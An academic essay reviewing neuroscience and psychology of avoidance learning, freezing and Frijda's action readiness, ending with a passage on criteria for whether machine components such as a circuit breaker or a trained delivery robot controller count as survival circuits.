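Contingency degradation is also difficult to use with avoidance. Suppose the chance of shock is 80 per cent if the rat stays and zero if it crosses, so that the contingency of shock on crossing is −0.8. The experimenter can bring this to zero by delivering shocks 80 per cent of the time whatever the rat does, but shocks that follow crossing may punish crossing, and the extra shocks may also make the rat freeze. The alternative is to cancel all the shocks, but that is ordinary extinction, and a rat that always crosses, like Solomon's dogs, never notices the change. An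 animal given free food does notice, because it receives pellets it did not earn.

An experimenter can avoid both problems by presenting the safety signal whether or not the rat responds. This tests if the rat responds to produce the signal, but a rat that keeps responding may still be doing so to prevent the shock.

### Devaluation results for avoidance

Fernando and colleagues published evidence from devaluation for avoidance in 2014, although LeDoux and Daw wrote in 2018 that none was yet available. They used morphine to raise the value of a safety signal and concluded that the signal strengthens a habit. The rats did not press the lever more while the signal was absent, but they did once it returned. This rules out the usual explanation for a lack of change, which is that the treatment failed to alter the signal's value.

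By contrast, giving rats the shock itself under morphine reduced their avoidance in a later test. The test included no shocks, so the rats could not have learned during it that the shock had changed. Researchers look for the same pattern in food experiments, and it suggests that the rats were responding to prevent something they now minded less. The evidence is weaker than that from a food experiment with two flavours, because a drop in fear could also have reduced their avoidance.

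If both conclusions are right, a rat's lever press can be a habit with respect to the safety signal and still be sensitive to the value of the shock. "Habit" would then describe the relation between a response and one of its outcomes, so testing only one outcome could not show that the whole response is a habit.

Devaluation is easier with people, because an experimenter can tell them that a harm is now weaker or gone. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that tried to produce habits in healthy people through repetition. Two used versions of an avoidance task. Participants learned simple responses to particular cues, then the experimenters weakened the punishments and tested, without feedback, whether the participants still responded. The paper counts all five experiments as failures, because long practice did not produce the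 expected shift towards habit.

Two of the five used the task in which Tricomi and colleagues had reported such a shift in 2009, so the problem was not limited to avoidance. People may need far more practice than a laboratory can provide, or they may pay closer attention to the instructions in a test than to everyday routines. Repetition alone has not reliably turned human avoidance into a habit.

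LeDoux and Daw argued mainly from brain evidence that avoidance can be goal-directed. Avoidance after moderate training depends on circuits much like those that support goal-directed pressing for food. They also had good evidence that these circuits differ from the ones for freezing.

### Separating freezing from avoidance

In *The role of amygdala nuclei in the expression of auditory signaled two-way active avoidance*, Choi, Cain and LeDoux (2010) trained rats to cross a divided box when they heard a tone. Once the rats' avoidance had stopped improving, the experimenters damaged different parts of the amygdala. Damage to the lateral and basal nuclei impaired avoidance, while damage to the central nucleus had little effect. Some of the lesions used a chemical that kills cells but spares the nerve fibres passing between them, so the impairment came from losing the cells.

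Choi and colleagues also destroyed the central nucleus on both sides in rats that had failed to learn the task in three days. These rats began to avoid at once. Apparently they had been ready to cross, but reactions such as freezing had stopped them.

The same laboratory found a similar rescue without a warning tone, using a version of Sidman's procedure in which crossing the box postpones the next shock. The experimenters chose it partly because more rats fail at it, and they wanted enough poor avoiders to study. Lazaro-Munoz, LeDoux and Cain (2008), in *Performance of well-trained sidman active avoidance in rats is amygdala-independent*, reported that about 20 per cent of rats failed to learn, and that destroying the central nucleus rescued avoidance in these rats. Laughlin and colleagues later helped poor avoiders without surgery by lengthening the warning signal, after which every rat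 avoided perfectly.

Later experiments in LeDoux's laboratory examined the two routes further. Rats had 30 trials a day, each with a tone lasting up to 15 seconds. They could prevent the shock by crossing during the tone. The experimenters either destroyed a brain structure before training or silenced it temporarily with muscimol, a drug that inhibits nerve cells. The infralimbic and prelimbic cortex are neighbouring regions of the rat's frontal lobe, and the shell and core are parts of the nucleus accumbens.

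| Treatment | Treated / control rats | Freezing to the tone | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central amygdala destroyed before training | 7 / 7 | Less in the first session | More in the first session |
| Infralimbic cortex destroyed before training | 8 / 8 | More | Less |
| Prelimbic cortex destroyed before training | 8 / 8 | No difference | No difference |
| Infralimbic cortex silenced for the first session | 8 / 8 | More over all five sessions | Less over all five sessions |
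| Infralimbic cortex silenced for the fifth session | 9 / 9 | More in that session | Less in that session |
| Accumbens shell silenced for the fourth session | 13 / 13 | More | Less |
| Accumbens core silenced for the fourth session | 6 / 6 | Not scored | No difference |

The groups were small, but destroying the infralimbic cortex had effects large enough to be clear with eight rats per group. Before training, rats with infralimbic or central amygdala damage crossed the empty box about as often as controls, and rats with a silenced accumbens shell moved between the compartments normally in the pauses between tones, about 1.5 times a minute. A general movement problem therefore does not explain the effects.

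Central amygdala lesions reliably reduced freezing and improved avoidance only in the first session, when the control rats were still learning to cross. In later sessions the controls largely caught up. These results are weaker than the claim that such lesions abolish freezing and improve avoidance.

### From the amygdala to the accumbens

The accumbens experiments also tested whether avoidance depends on communication between the basal amygdala and the shell. Each half of the brain has both structures. In some rats, the experimenters silenced the basal amygdala in one half and the shell in the other, so neither half had a complete route. For comparison, they silenced both structures in the same half in other rats, which left the route in the other half intact.

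The nine rats with no complete route waited for the shock before crossing on about 21 of the 30 trials. The five rats with one intact route did so on about six trials, and controls on about five. Both treated groups had the same total amount of silenced tissue, so losing the connection must have caused the failure to avoid the shock.

Silencing the shell increased freezing during avoidance sessions, but it had no effect on freezing in rats that had learned only that the tone predicted shock. Nor did it increase freezing when rats with avoidance training heard the tone in an undivided chamber. The shell therefore does not seem to suppress freezing directly. Rats that could not use the avoidance route appear to have fallen back on their innate reaction. (The last comparison had only five rats in each group, so it could easily have missed a small effect.)

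In a different laboratory, rats with permanent damage to the nucleus accumbens avoided shock more actively than controls, which is hard to fit with this account. The rats that avoided best were also the worst at choosing the more valuable of two rewards. The experimenters suggest that, with the accumbens gone, the dorsal striatum takes over and links stimuli to responses more strongly. A rat could then avoid well through habit even after losing goal-directed control. Temporary silencing would not allow time for such a change.

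The basal amygdala is also involved in both avoidance and freezing. Destroying it after training reduces learned freezing, although rats can learn to freeze at a tone without it. It sends signals to both the central nucleus and the accumbens, so the routes to freezing and avoidance may divide there.

### Does the central amygdala only get in the way?

*The amygdala*, a review of how the structure guides approach and avoidance, suggests another explanation for the rescued rats, which is that central lesions may have weakened the general motivational effect of the shock. If the shock mattered less, the rats might also have frozen less and had more opportunity to cross. Freezing would still be an obstacle to avoidance, but the lesion would have acted on motivation as well as on freezing itself.

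A result from LeDoux's laboratory also suggests that freezing is not the only obstacle to avoidance. After the first session, the experimenters injected the central nucleus with a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, which lasting memories need. The rats avoided more the next day, but they did not freeze measurably less than controls in any session. Freezing was already fairly low, so the experimenters might have missed a small reduction. If there was no reduction, the central nucleus must also oppose avoidance in some other way.

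The central nucleus can also help avoidance. Rats that have learned an avoidance task with no warning signal respond more vigorously when they hear a tone that has previously preceded shock. Kim, Farb and colleagues (2022), in *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, found that this increase depends on the central nucleus. So a structure that drives an innate reaction can also add motivation to a learned action, and whether removing it helps or hurts avoidance depends on the task.

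Avoidance also depends on how imminent the threat is. According to *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, rodents can avoid a highly imminent threat only when the central amygdala is suppressed. Stimulating its cells that contain the chemical somatostatin impairs avoidance, and inhibiting them improves it. This is much more precise evidence than a lesion can give, and it supports the view that the poor avoiders had too much activity in the central amygdala.

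### What makes the rat switch

Early in training, a rat freezes at the tone, and later it crosses instead. LeDoux and his colleagues think the infralimbic cortex brings about this change by restraining the central amygdala. Because the infralimbic cortex excites its targets, it would have to do this indirectly. It sends fibres to clusters of inhibitory cells in the amygdala, which can quiet the central amygdala. In support of this, rats without an infralimbic cortex showed more activity in the central amygdala after hearing the tone, as measured by c-Fos, a protein that nerve cells make after they have been active.

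Silencing the infralimbic cortex in the first session made the rats freeze more and avoid less over all five sessions, even though the drug had worn off by the second. Silencing it on the fifth day affected only that day. The infralimbic cortex therefore seems to help rats both suppress freezing in the moment and learn to suppress it.

The experimenters also played the tone in other chambers, where the rats could not make the avoidance response. Control rats froze less there after three sessions of avoidance training than after one, and silencing the infralimbic cortex brought the freezing back. Extinction may explain both results, because each successful crossing gave the rats a tone without a shock, and extinction also depends on the infralimbic cortex. The results therefore don't establish that the rats had learned they had control and had become less afraid everywhere.

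LeDoux's group argues against extinction because the tone must keep predicting shock to motivate avoidance. This need not be so, because in the actor–critic model the preference for crossing survives when the tone has almost no negative value left. A better test would give other rats the same tones and shocks with no control over them. The laboratory used such a comparison in its accumbens work, where rats that could avoid shock had about 311 active cells in the shell per tissue section, against 176 in partners without control. A similar comparison of freezing would show whether control reduces it.

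Research in mice suggests that the infralimbic switch is more complicated. *Infralimbic parvalbumin neural activity facilitates cued threat avoidance* examined cells that inhibit the main excitatory cells of the infralimbic cortex. Activity in these inhibitory cells helped mice avoid the threat, but it should have hindered them if more infralimbic output always meant more avoidance. The pattern or timing of the output may matter more than its total amount.

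The frontal region needed for avoidance may also depend on the apparatus, so a circuit found with one apparatus may not be the circuit for avoidance in general. In the two-compartment box, a rat has to enter a place where it has been shocked, which gives it a reason to freeze. In another task, a rat avoids the shock by stepping onto a platform that is always safe. *Active avoidance requires inhibitory signaling in the rodent prelimbic prefrontal cortex* reports that silencing the prelimbic cortex impaired avoidance in the platform task without affecting freezing, although destroying the same region made no difference in the two-compartment box.

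### The proposal of three phases

LeDoux and Daw add habit to the two kinds of learning in Mowrer's theory and describe three phases of avoidance. First, the tone elicits freezing through the lateral amygdala, central amygdala and periaqueductal grey. Then the infralimbic cortex suppresses the freezing, and avoidance depends on the lateral amygdala, basal amygdala and accumbens. With long training, avoidance becomes a habit and no longer needs the amygdala. They expect the habit to depend on the dorsolateral striatum, as habits learned for food do, but as of 2018 nobody had tested this for avoidance.

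There is a good explanation for why Pavlovian learning comes first in avoidance. Rats that lose the lateral and basal amygdala before training can still learn to press for food, although their pressing is insensitive to devaluation from the beginning. The same damage prevents them from learning avoidance. LeDoux and Daw suggest that food can strengthen a response by itself, whereas the absence of a shock can do so only if the rat already expects one. Rats learn to expect the shock through Pavlovian learning in the lateral amygdala.

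This explains why the rat must learn about the tone before it can learn to avoid, but not why it must act for a goal before it forms a habit. The actor–critic also requires a prediction of the shock, yet it builds up a preference for crossing without representing the shock as an outcome. LeDoux and Daw themselves say that habits for food can develop alongside goal-directed actions and influence behaviour early in training. The second and third phases may therefore overlap, with the balance between them changing during training.

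Evidence for the last phase comes mainly from overtrained animals. Lazaro-Munoz and colleagues gave rats 15 daily sessions of the version without a warning tone and then damaged the amygdala. Rats that had learned to avoid well continued to do so. Poremba and Gabriel reported in 1999 that in rabbits, too, the amygdala becomes less important with long training.

But in the experiment by Choi and colleagues, lesions of the lateral and basal amygdala still impaired rats that had reached their best level of avoidance. A steady, successful response can therefore depend on the amygdala. The two experiments differed in the amount of training and in whether a tone warned of the shock, so comparing them cannot show that training alone caused the different results.

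The age of a memory may also matter. *Lateral and Basal Amygdala Account for Opposite Behavioral Responses* tested rats four weeks after they had learned to associate a tone with shock. Rats without the lateral amygdala still moved away from the tone, but 13 rats without the basal amygdala failed to avoid it. A response can therefore stop depending on the lateral amygdala as the memory ages, and long training gives memories time to age. This would not explain why some rats can still avoid without the basal amygdala as well, but it means that not needing one part of the amygdala is poor evidence that a response is a habit.

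Even if a response did not depend on the amygdala at all, that would not prove it is a habit. LeDoux and Daw infer that it is by analogy with lever pressing for food, which requires the lateral and basal nuclei when it is goal-directed but not once it is habitual. The analogy is reasonable, but a direct test would be to devalue the shock or the safety signal after both short and long training and compare the results. The infralimbic, amygdala and accumbens experiments did not include devaluation.

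Persistent avoidance is an equally unreliable sign of habit. Bravo-Rivera, Roman-Ortiz and colleagues (2015), in *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum*, trained rats to step onto a platform to avoid a shock signalled by a tone, then played the tone without shock over two days. Rats that still stepped onto the platform the next day had more activity in the prelimbic cortex, the basal amygdala and the ventral striatum, and less in the infralimbic cortex.

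The basal amygdala and ventral striatum belong to the circuit that LeDoux and Daw assign to goal-directed avoidance. These rats may have kept going to the platform because they still wrongly expected a shock, which would make their avoidance goal-directed. The evidence is only correlational, and the experimenters measured activity after the rats had behaved differently, so the avoidance may have caused some of that activity.

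The three-phase account makes better sense of an old dispute. LeDoux and Daw point out that much of the evidence against avoidance as an instrumental action came from animals trained for so long that their responses might have become habits. They also argue against Bolles's view that avoidance is innate flight, because conditioned flight shares its circuits with freezing, and because crossing a box looks quite different from a sudden burst of running. There is therefore a strong case that reaction differs from action. It is also plausible that avoidance changes from action to habit, but the argument for this rests much more on analogy.

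### Avoiding a harm that has never happened

A rat that crosses the box has felt the shock and learned what crossing does. Deliberative avoidance goes beyond such experience by drawing on a mental map of the surroundings, memories of particular events, or a general understanding of how similar situations unfold. For example, someone who has never been in a flood, or used the road out of a valley to escape one, might still leave by that road after hearing that a dam upstream has cracked.

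An experiment on deliberative avoidance has to prevent the subject from learning the answer directly. The coin experiment by Wang, Lee and colleagues did this by having people explore the task before any shocks. It shows that people can use deliberation to avoid harm. The evidence from mice that fled to a remembered shelter is less certain, since they may only have retrieved a stored destination.

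LeDoux and Daw think deliberative actions probably depend on the hippocampus, which supports spatial maps and memories of events, and on the prefrontal areas used for working memory. Their evidence comes from studies of rewards. Rats with hippocampal damage still press less for a food that has lost its value, so they don't need the hippocampus to use a simple link between an action and its outcome. But inactivating the hippocampus impairs choices that require planning over several steps. These findings suggest that acting for a known outcome and working out a new one depend on partly separate systems.

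The best-known effect of hippocampal damage on avoidance is to improve it. In *Hippocampus and Two-Way Active Avoidance Conditioning*, Wang, Bast and colleagues (2015) note that hippocampal lesions tend to make rats better at crossing a box to avoid shock. A usual explanation is that a normal rat is held back by its memory of being shocked in the compartment it now has to enter. Wang and colleagues found that temporary inactivation and permanent damage have contrasting effects, so it is risky to infer the normal role of the hippocampus from lesions alone.

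These results do not count against LeDoux and Daw's proposal, because a rat can learn to cross the box from direct experience, without planning. A suitable experiment would let rats learn the layout of a maze in safety, make one place dangerous without letting them travel there, and then test whether they avoid routes that lead to it. If inactivating the hippocampus removed this ability but left ordinary avoidance intact, that would be good evidence for a separate circuit. LeDoux and Daw said in 2018 that researchers had hardly studied this kind of avoidance and only expected the results from reward studies to carry over.

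Conscious deliberation is even harder to locate. People can combine separately learned facts to make a choice without being able to report their reasoning. For example, they may prefer one picture because of its indirect link with a reward. Flexible avoidance in a rat is therefore not evidence of conscious planning. LeDoux and Daw give conscious fear a role in explicit plans to avoid harm, but they acknowledge that fairly little research has examined its neural basis. The existing research suggests that prefrontal working-memory circuits are active when people feel fear, but it does not show that the feeling, rather than the nonconscious processing that accompanies it, changes their decisions.

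## What does action readiness add?

A person in danger can act quickly, without a plan, and still do something sensible that is neither innate nor habitual. Suppose a woman at home hears a man forcing the front door. She might run out of the back door, hide in a cupboard, or lock herself in the bathroom. She may never have locked the bathroom door against anyone before, and she may do it before thinking about it. The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda attributed such behaviour to a state of action readiness, in which a person is prepared to change their relation to something but not committed to a particular movement. The woman is ready to get out of the man's reach, and any of the three actions could achieve that.

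Frijda set out the idea of action readiness in *The Emotions* (1986), borrowing the term from the philosopher John Dewey. He held that kinds of emotion differ mainly in the action readiness they involve.

### How an event produces an impulse

Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014), in *Impulsive action*, call an action impulsive when no deliberation or conscious goal comes before it. Such an action begins with an appraisal of what an event means for the person, made within a fraction of a second and mostly without awareness. Part of the appraisal concerns what the event may do to her, and part concerns affordances, the possibilities for action that the surroundings offer, such as a back door or a key in a lock. The event must also affect something she cares about, such as her life, her self-esteem or someone else's welfare. If it does, the appraisal produces a readiness to act with a certain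 aim and urgency.

According to Frijda's *Impulsive action and motivation* (2010), people then perform whichever actions in their repertoire fit both this aim and the affordances they perceive. The woman may lock the bathroom door if she notices the key, and otherwise run or hide. If no action fits, there may be no impulse at all. A skilled badminton player can respond at once to a disguised drop shot, while a novice may stand "frozen" because they see nothing useful to do. Freezing in rats looks similar, but it is itself a response to danger.

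An impulsive action is unplanned but still has to achieve something. Frijda and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts what a possible movement would feel and look like, and that this prediction begins to activate the movement. They think the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, forms these predictions and passes them to motor areas. Patients with damage there have difficulty miming how to use a hammer or a comb, although they can copy someone else's mime. But miming on request differs greatly from escaping an intruder, so this evidence supports the general mechanism better than its role in emotional impulses.

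Frijda distinguished many modes of action readiness. *Emotion categorization (N.Frijda)*, a summary from the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), pairs approach with desire, avoidance with fear, attending with interest, rejecting with disgust, an "agonistic" or hostile mode with anger, and submitting with humility. Other modes are changes in general activity, such as free activation in joy and deactivation in sorrow. The pairings are loose. Frijda and colleagues, for example, link submission with awe instead of humility.

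These modes do not match LeDoux's survival circuits one for one. Hostility can serve defence or competition for a mate, which LeDoux assigns to different circuits. A threatened animal may be ready to get away or to fight, so the defence circuit can support more than one mode. Readiness to avoid something is therefore not the same thing as an active defence circuit.

### One aim, several movements

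| Kind of control | Fixed when the threat appears | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | The pattern of movement | Mainly its strength |
| Defensive reaction | An innate response, such as flight | Its direction and duration |
| Habit | A learned response | Details of the movement |
| Action readiness | The aim, such as getting out of reach | Which action achieves it |
| Plan | Neither aim nor action | Both, until the person has compared the outcomes |

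Suppose a woman hears a burglar break the lock on her front door. She startles, much as she would in any house, and may then freeze on the stairs. If she decided last year to respond to a burglary by locking herself in the bathroom and phoning the police, she also has a plan to carry out. Action readiness requires no such decision. It is a readiness to keep away from the man, so if the bathroom key is missing, she does something else that keeps her away from him.

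Frijda and colleagues say that observers infer a motive from this kind of substitution, in which several different actions serve the same end. The mice that Vale, Evans and Branco tested partly meet this standard, because they fled or froze depending on whether their shelter was open, and either response could help them avoid capture. However, an animal with two innate responses and a simple rule for choosing between them would behave the same way. The evidence would be stronger if a mouse whose usual escape was blocked protected itself in a third way that it had never used before.

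In a paper submitted after his death, Frijda held that all animals prepare for movement, and that more recently evolved ones, such as birds and mammals, also prepare for directed action. This boundary is doubtful because larval zebrafish can take hiding places into account when they have time.

### Control precedence

Frijda used the term "control precedence" for the way a state of readiness takes over behaviour. The person attends to whatever bears on her aim and neglects other activities. If interrupted, she returns to the aim and continues until she achieves it. The woman looking for the key forgets the pan on the stove, and if her phone rings, she goes on looking. LeDoux describes a similar takeover when a threat stops an animal from eating or mating.

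This priority can last longer than it is useful. For example, people may go on reproaching someone who has already apologised. Frijda and colleagues also cite a finding that violent marital fights involve more knife stabs than the average knife killing. This is weak evidence for control precedence, because the attackers may also have differed in what they intended. In other research, people rated how urgent and persistent their behaviour was during a past emotional incident. The higher the total, the more intense they said the emotion had been. But someone who remembers an incident as intense may rate everything about it higher.

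A person can also be in several states of readiness at once. In one diary study, 31 per cent of reported emotional episodes involved more than one emotion. Someone angry with their spouse may also want to avoid hurting them, and this can hold the anger back without any conscious decision. An animal that is ready both to approach something and to avoid it may stop halfway. An experimenter who measured only movement could mistake this for freezing.

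Frijda and colleagues conclude that people control many of their impulses with other impulses. *Clarifying the Role of Negative Emotions in the Origin and Control of Impulsive Actions* objects that Frijda's framework does not make clear how one impulse overrides another. Its example is a person who feels like hitting a broken coffee machine but checks the plug instead. Frijda and colleagues name brain regions that help to stop or replace an impulsive action, including parts of the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, but they do not specify how strong an impulse must be to override another. Learning models with a Pavlovian bias are more exact, because they give each influence a weight and calculate the chance of each response.

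### What people report about their own readiness

In *Relations among emotion, appraisal, and emotional action readiness* (1989), Frijda, Kuipers and ter Schure reported two studies covering 32 emotional states. People recalled occasions when they had been in these states and completed questionnaires about how they had appraised each situation and what they had felt ready to do. Both sets of answers differed between emotions, and each helped to distinguish emotions in ways the other did not. Particular patterns of appraisal also predicted particular modes of readiness.

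These results fit Frijda's claim that appraisal produces readiness, but correlations between remembered experiences cannot establish whether appraisal or readiness came first. People also know that fear is supposed to make them want to get away, and they may use this knowledge to fill gaps in their memory of being afraid. Some of the pattern could therefore come from the shared meaning of the word "fear".

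The same difficulty affects later work. Fontaine and Scherer, in *Emotion is for doing*, included 16 of Frijda's action tendencies in GRID, a questionnaire about what emotion words mean. They found three underlying dimensions. The strongest contrasted defensive with appetitive tendencies. Of the other two, one contrasted disengagement with intervention, and the other contrasted submission with attack. People therefore seem to understand emotions partly in terms of defence, but their understanding of the words is poor evidence about how the brain prepares for danger.

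### Scarantino's revision of basic emotion theory

Scarantino uses Frijda's idea to repair a theory associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman. In this theory, each basic emotion is an "affect program" that evolved to deal with a recurrent problem. Learning can change what activates the program, but its output is much less flexible. Once fear begins, it produces a cascade of facial expressions, bodily changes, and preset and learned actions. Ekman did not regard emotions as reflexes, since the same event may frighten one person and not another, but Scarantino argues that the program would work like a reflex once it had started.

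If Ekman were right, each emotion should have a bodily signature, a set of changes that reliably occur together and differ from those of other emotions. Decades of research have not demonstrated such signatures, and some psychologists, including Barrett, concluded that no affect program lies behind the varied responses. Scarantino keeps the program but lets learning alter what basic fear makes a person do, as well as what activates it. In his account, the program normally produces a tendency to act that takes priority over other behaviour, as Frijda proposed.

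Scarantino thinks a fixed output made little evolutionary sense, because dangers vary too much for one set of movements to deal with them. He makes an exception for threats that need an instant response, such as an object that suddenly looms. *Emotional Action* quotes an example from Charles Darwin, who put his face close to the glass in front of a puff adder at the London Zoo, determined not to move if it struck. The snake struck, and he jumped back a yard or two. He knew the glass was there, so he had no reason to expect that jumping would prevent a bite.

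The exception should probably depend on the time available rather than on the looming itself. The mice that chose between fleeing and freezing also saw a looming shape, but they had enough time to choose flexibly. Larval zebrafish make less use of their surroundings in their fastest escapes.

The revised theory is harder to test than Ekman's because varied responses no longer count against it. Scarantino also argues that evidence about fear in general does not refute a theory of basic fear, the narrower state he defines. He compares this with memory research, where a finding about long-term memory need not bear on a theory of short-term memory. But he accepts that the narrower category must support scientifically interesting generalisations. For example, people in basic fear should use whichever response best protects them and keep trying to protect themselves when interrupted. An experimenter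 could test this by blocking one response and offering another while giving the person a competing task.

### How LeDoux and Scarantino differ

LeDoux and Scarantino agree that circuits below the cortex respond to a threat by putting the brain and body into a general defensive state. They also agree that cognitive systems can then adapt behaviour to the circumstances, and that a person can be in this state without feeling it. Scarantino can therefore attribute basic fear to infants and other animals without first finding out what they feel.

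Scarantino and LeDoux differ on how much this state explains. For Scarantino, basic fear is a hidden state that causes defensive behaviour. LeDoux is more tentative about whether the state causes behaviour, and has suggested that responses such as freezing contribute to it. In Scarantino's account, a rat crosses the box partly because it is in a defensive state. In LeDoux's, the tone might act through several routes to produce freezing, arousal and the motivation to cross, and all these changes together would make up the defensive state.

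Some evidence from rats supports an intermediate state between detecting a threat and acting on it. A tone that has preceded shock can strengthen an avoidance response that the rats learned without the tone, so the tone must act through something more general than a direct link to that response. This could be a defensive state of the whole animal or a narrower motivational signal from the central amygdala, and the result does not distinguish between them.

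LeDoux reserves the word "fear" for feelings. Scarantino replies that people also use emotion words to explain behaviour, as when someone says that Tom shot the bear because he was afraid. He thinks LeDoux's usage could create a new misunderstanding among the many emotion researchers who distinguish fear from the feeling of it. They may read that fear depends on the cortex and wrongly conclude that the defence system is there. Either usage is compatible with action readiness.

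### Could goals do the same work?

If ordinary goal-directed control can explain emotional behaviour, there may be no need for a special state of readiness. The psychologist Agnes Moors defends a view of this kind. Her *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories* (2017) combines an appraisal theory with James Russell's theory that emotional episodes are psychological constructions. In a companion article, she called the integrated theory "radically goal-directed".

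On a goal-directed account, the woman wants to be safe and chooses the action that seems most likely to keep her safe. Suppose her chance of harm is 10 per cent if she locks herself in, 20 per cent if she runs and 30 per cent if she hides (the figures are invented). She locks herself in, but if the key is missing and the first figure rises to 60 per cent, she runs. She need not compare these options consciously, since LeDoux and Daw also think that much deliberation is nonconscious. The goal of safety would explain why her aim stays the same while her movements change, and "readiness to avoid" would just describe her pursuit of that goal.

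Frijda and colleagues reply that impulsive action needs no explicit representation of a goal, because the threat, whether in front of the person or in her mind, guides the action until she has finished. But they also say the brain predicts an action's effects and evaluates them against what the action should accomplish, which is close to LeDoux and Daw's definition of goal-directed behaviour. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Frijda and colleagues contrast impulses with deliberate goal-directed action, and a goal-directed process could also be automatic.

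Frijda's side has a stronger reply in control precedence. Suppose the man at the door turns out to be the woman's brother, who has lost his keys. The expected harm falls to zero, and a person who only compared outcomes would have no reason to stay in the bathroom. If she remains ready to flee for a while, something other than the present value of safety must be keeping her ready. Moors could answer that changing course takes effort, or that the woman now wants to make certain who it is. A fair test would compare an emotional action with an unemotional one that was equally valuable and equally hard to stop. Frijda's account predicts that people will take longer to abandon the emotional action once its outcome no longer matters.

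The experiment by Krypotos and colleagues with geometrical objects comes close to this. Participants still tended to avoid the object paired with shock when avoiding it could not prevent anything. Because their response was only symbolic, the tendency seems to have concerned their relation to the object more than any particular movement. However, participants may still have disliked the object and wanted it further away, and that goal would also explain the result.

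### Layer or link?

Action readiness is better understood as a link between detecting a threat and acting on it than as another layer of control. Habits and goal-directed actions each have their own way of selecting a response, but readiness has no response of its own. Frijda and colleagues describe it as the partial activation of skills the person already has. The woman turns the key as she would on any other evening, but getting away from the man now takes priority over everything else she was doing.

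In *Viewpoints*, a 2019 discussion of fear led by Mobbs, the neuroscientist Kay Tye likewise describes fear as an intermediate process between sensing and choosing an action. Her example is a grazing deer that hears a twig snap. In open country, where a predator could not hide, the deer may go on eating. Near dense brush, the same sound may put it in a state of fear, and it then hides, flees or fights depending on how close the predator is. Ralph Adolphs, another contributor, says that a state of fear has no effect unless it connects with processes such as perception, memory and action planning. He also lists persistence among the properties that distinguish emotions from reflexes and fixed action patterns, which agrees with Frijda's account of control precedence.

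Some defensive responses don't need this link. The brainstem can produce a startle without it, and LeDoux's route from the amygdala to the periaqueductal grey can produce freezing without first setting an open-ended aim. Conversely, someone who hears about a cracked dam may avoid harm by leaving the valley without any urgency. Well-trained rats also keep avoiding shocks when they show little fear of the warning signal.

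Readiness is most useful for explaining cases between these extremes, in which an animal detects a threat, drops other activities and tries different ways of protecting itself. A threat that makes the animal freeze can also prepare it to use a learned or improvised action. If Moors is right, a sufficiently important goal can prepare the animal in this way without any special emotional mechanism. The animal would still need something to give protection priority and maintain that priority while the response changed.

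## Which layers must a component have to count as a survival circuit?

Frijda's idea of action readiness explains how protection can stay the priority while the response changes. An engineer who wants to know whether part of a machine is a survival circuit needs a more definite standard, and LeDoux does not appear to have given one. His main papers on survival circuits are about living things, and when he discusses AI, it is usually in connection with consciousness. For example, *Consciousness beyond the human case*, by LeDoux, Birch and colleagues, covers the main questions about AI and consciousness with a group of experts. In a June interview with Horgan (2026), published as *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*, LeDoux again defended the term "survival circuit", but mentioned AI only as one area where consciousness research has run into problems. The five criteria discussed here are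 therefore reconstructed from what he says about animals.

### What LeDoux's account settles

LeDoux defines a survival circuit by the function it evolved to serve rather than by the movements it produces. A robot that backs away from a flame and a pump that closes a valve when its liquid gets too hot could therefore have the same kind of circuit.

The word "evolved" does not fit the robot or the pump, because natural selection did not produce them. A better substitute for evolution is whatever process explains why a component is there, such as design or training. This history matters because a definition based only on what a component does now would include accidents. A laptop that crashes when it overheats stops producing heat, but nobody would say that it crashes in order to protect itself. The discussion below also assumes that a machine's response can count as innate if designers or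 training fixed it before the machine went into use.

The circuit also need not choose the animal's actions, since LeDoux assigns that role to a motivation system that the circuit engages. LeDoux does not claim that any one circuit in the brain detects danger, reacts to it, learns from it and also plans around it.

### Three roles for one stimulus

For the rat, the tone that predicts shock is a trigger, an incentive and a reinforcer. LeDoux shows that a tone paired with food has the same three roles:

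- **Trigger.** The tone can make a rat eat even when it is already full, because it activates circuits in the hypothalamus that manage energy.
- **Incentive.** The tone makes a rat press a bar for food more vigorously, provided the rat has already learned to press.
- **Reinforcer.** A hungry rat will learn to press a bar when the only result is that it hears the tone.

A stimulus can also have these roles without conditioning. Food makes a hungry animal eat, attracts it from a distance, and strengthens whatever response produced the food.

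A component can fill one of these roles without filling the others. A smoke detector's signal can trigger a sprinkler without making anything in the building more likely to use a learned response or learn a new one. The criteria below differ mainly in how many roles they require.

### Four cases

Scarantino defends his definition of basic fear using a standard for scientific definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A new definition should cover cases similar enough to those the old term covered, and the things it groups together should have enough in common to support interesting generalisations. This standard suits survival circuits equally well. A criterion for them is too broad if the things it includes support almost no generalisations, and too narrow if it leaves out circuits that LeDoux plainly includes.

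Four cases bring out the differences:

- A circuit breaker cuts the power when the current is dangerously high.
- A rat learns to avoid shock but cannot freeze. This is an idealised version of the rats with damage to the central amygdala, and the component in question is what remains of the defence circuit.
- An overtrained rat keeps avoiding shock after losing its amygdala. The component is whatever pathway now produces the avoidance response.
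- The controller of a delivery robot learns to keep a single penalty as low as possible. Collisions, overheating and late deliveries all add to the same total.

| Criterion | Circuit breaker | Rat that cannot freeze | Overtrained rat's remaining pathway | Single-penalty agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reflex is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the response may be learned | Only if training has produced a detector for one danger |
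| Coordinated reaction to a specific trigger | No, but a more elaborate breaker would pass | Only as a damaged circuit | No | Only if training has produced such a reaction |
| Reaction, plus motivation and reinforcement | No | Only as a damaged circuit | No | Only if training has produced all of these |
| Learned avoidance is enough | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster of properties | No | Yes | Probably not | Depends on what training has produced |

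### Is a reflex enough?

By the most permissive criterion, a component counts as a survival circuit if it detects one kind of danger and responds in a way that protects the system. A reflex meets this criterion, and so does anything more elaborate.

LeDoux's own work gives this view some support. In *Surviving threats*, LeDoux and Daw (2018) class both reflexes and fixed responses as innate behaviours. LeDoux traces survival circuits back to the protective mechanisms of single-celled organisms. He also allows the detector to be very simple. A rat can recognise a cat by particular chemicals in its odour, without forming a picture of the whole animal. It would therefore be inconsistent to exclude the circuit breaker merely because it measures only current.

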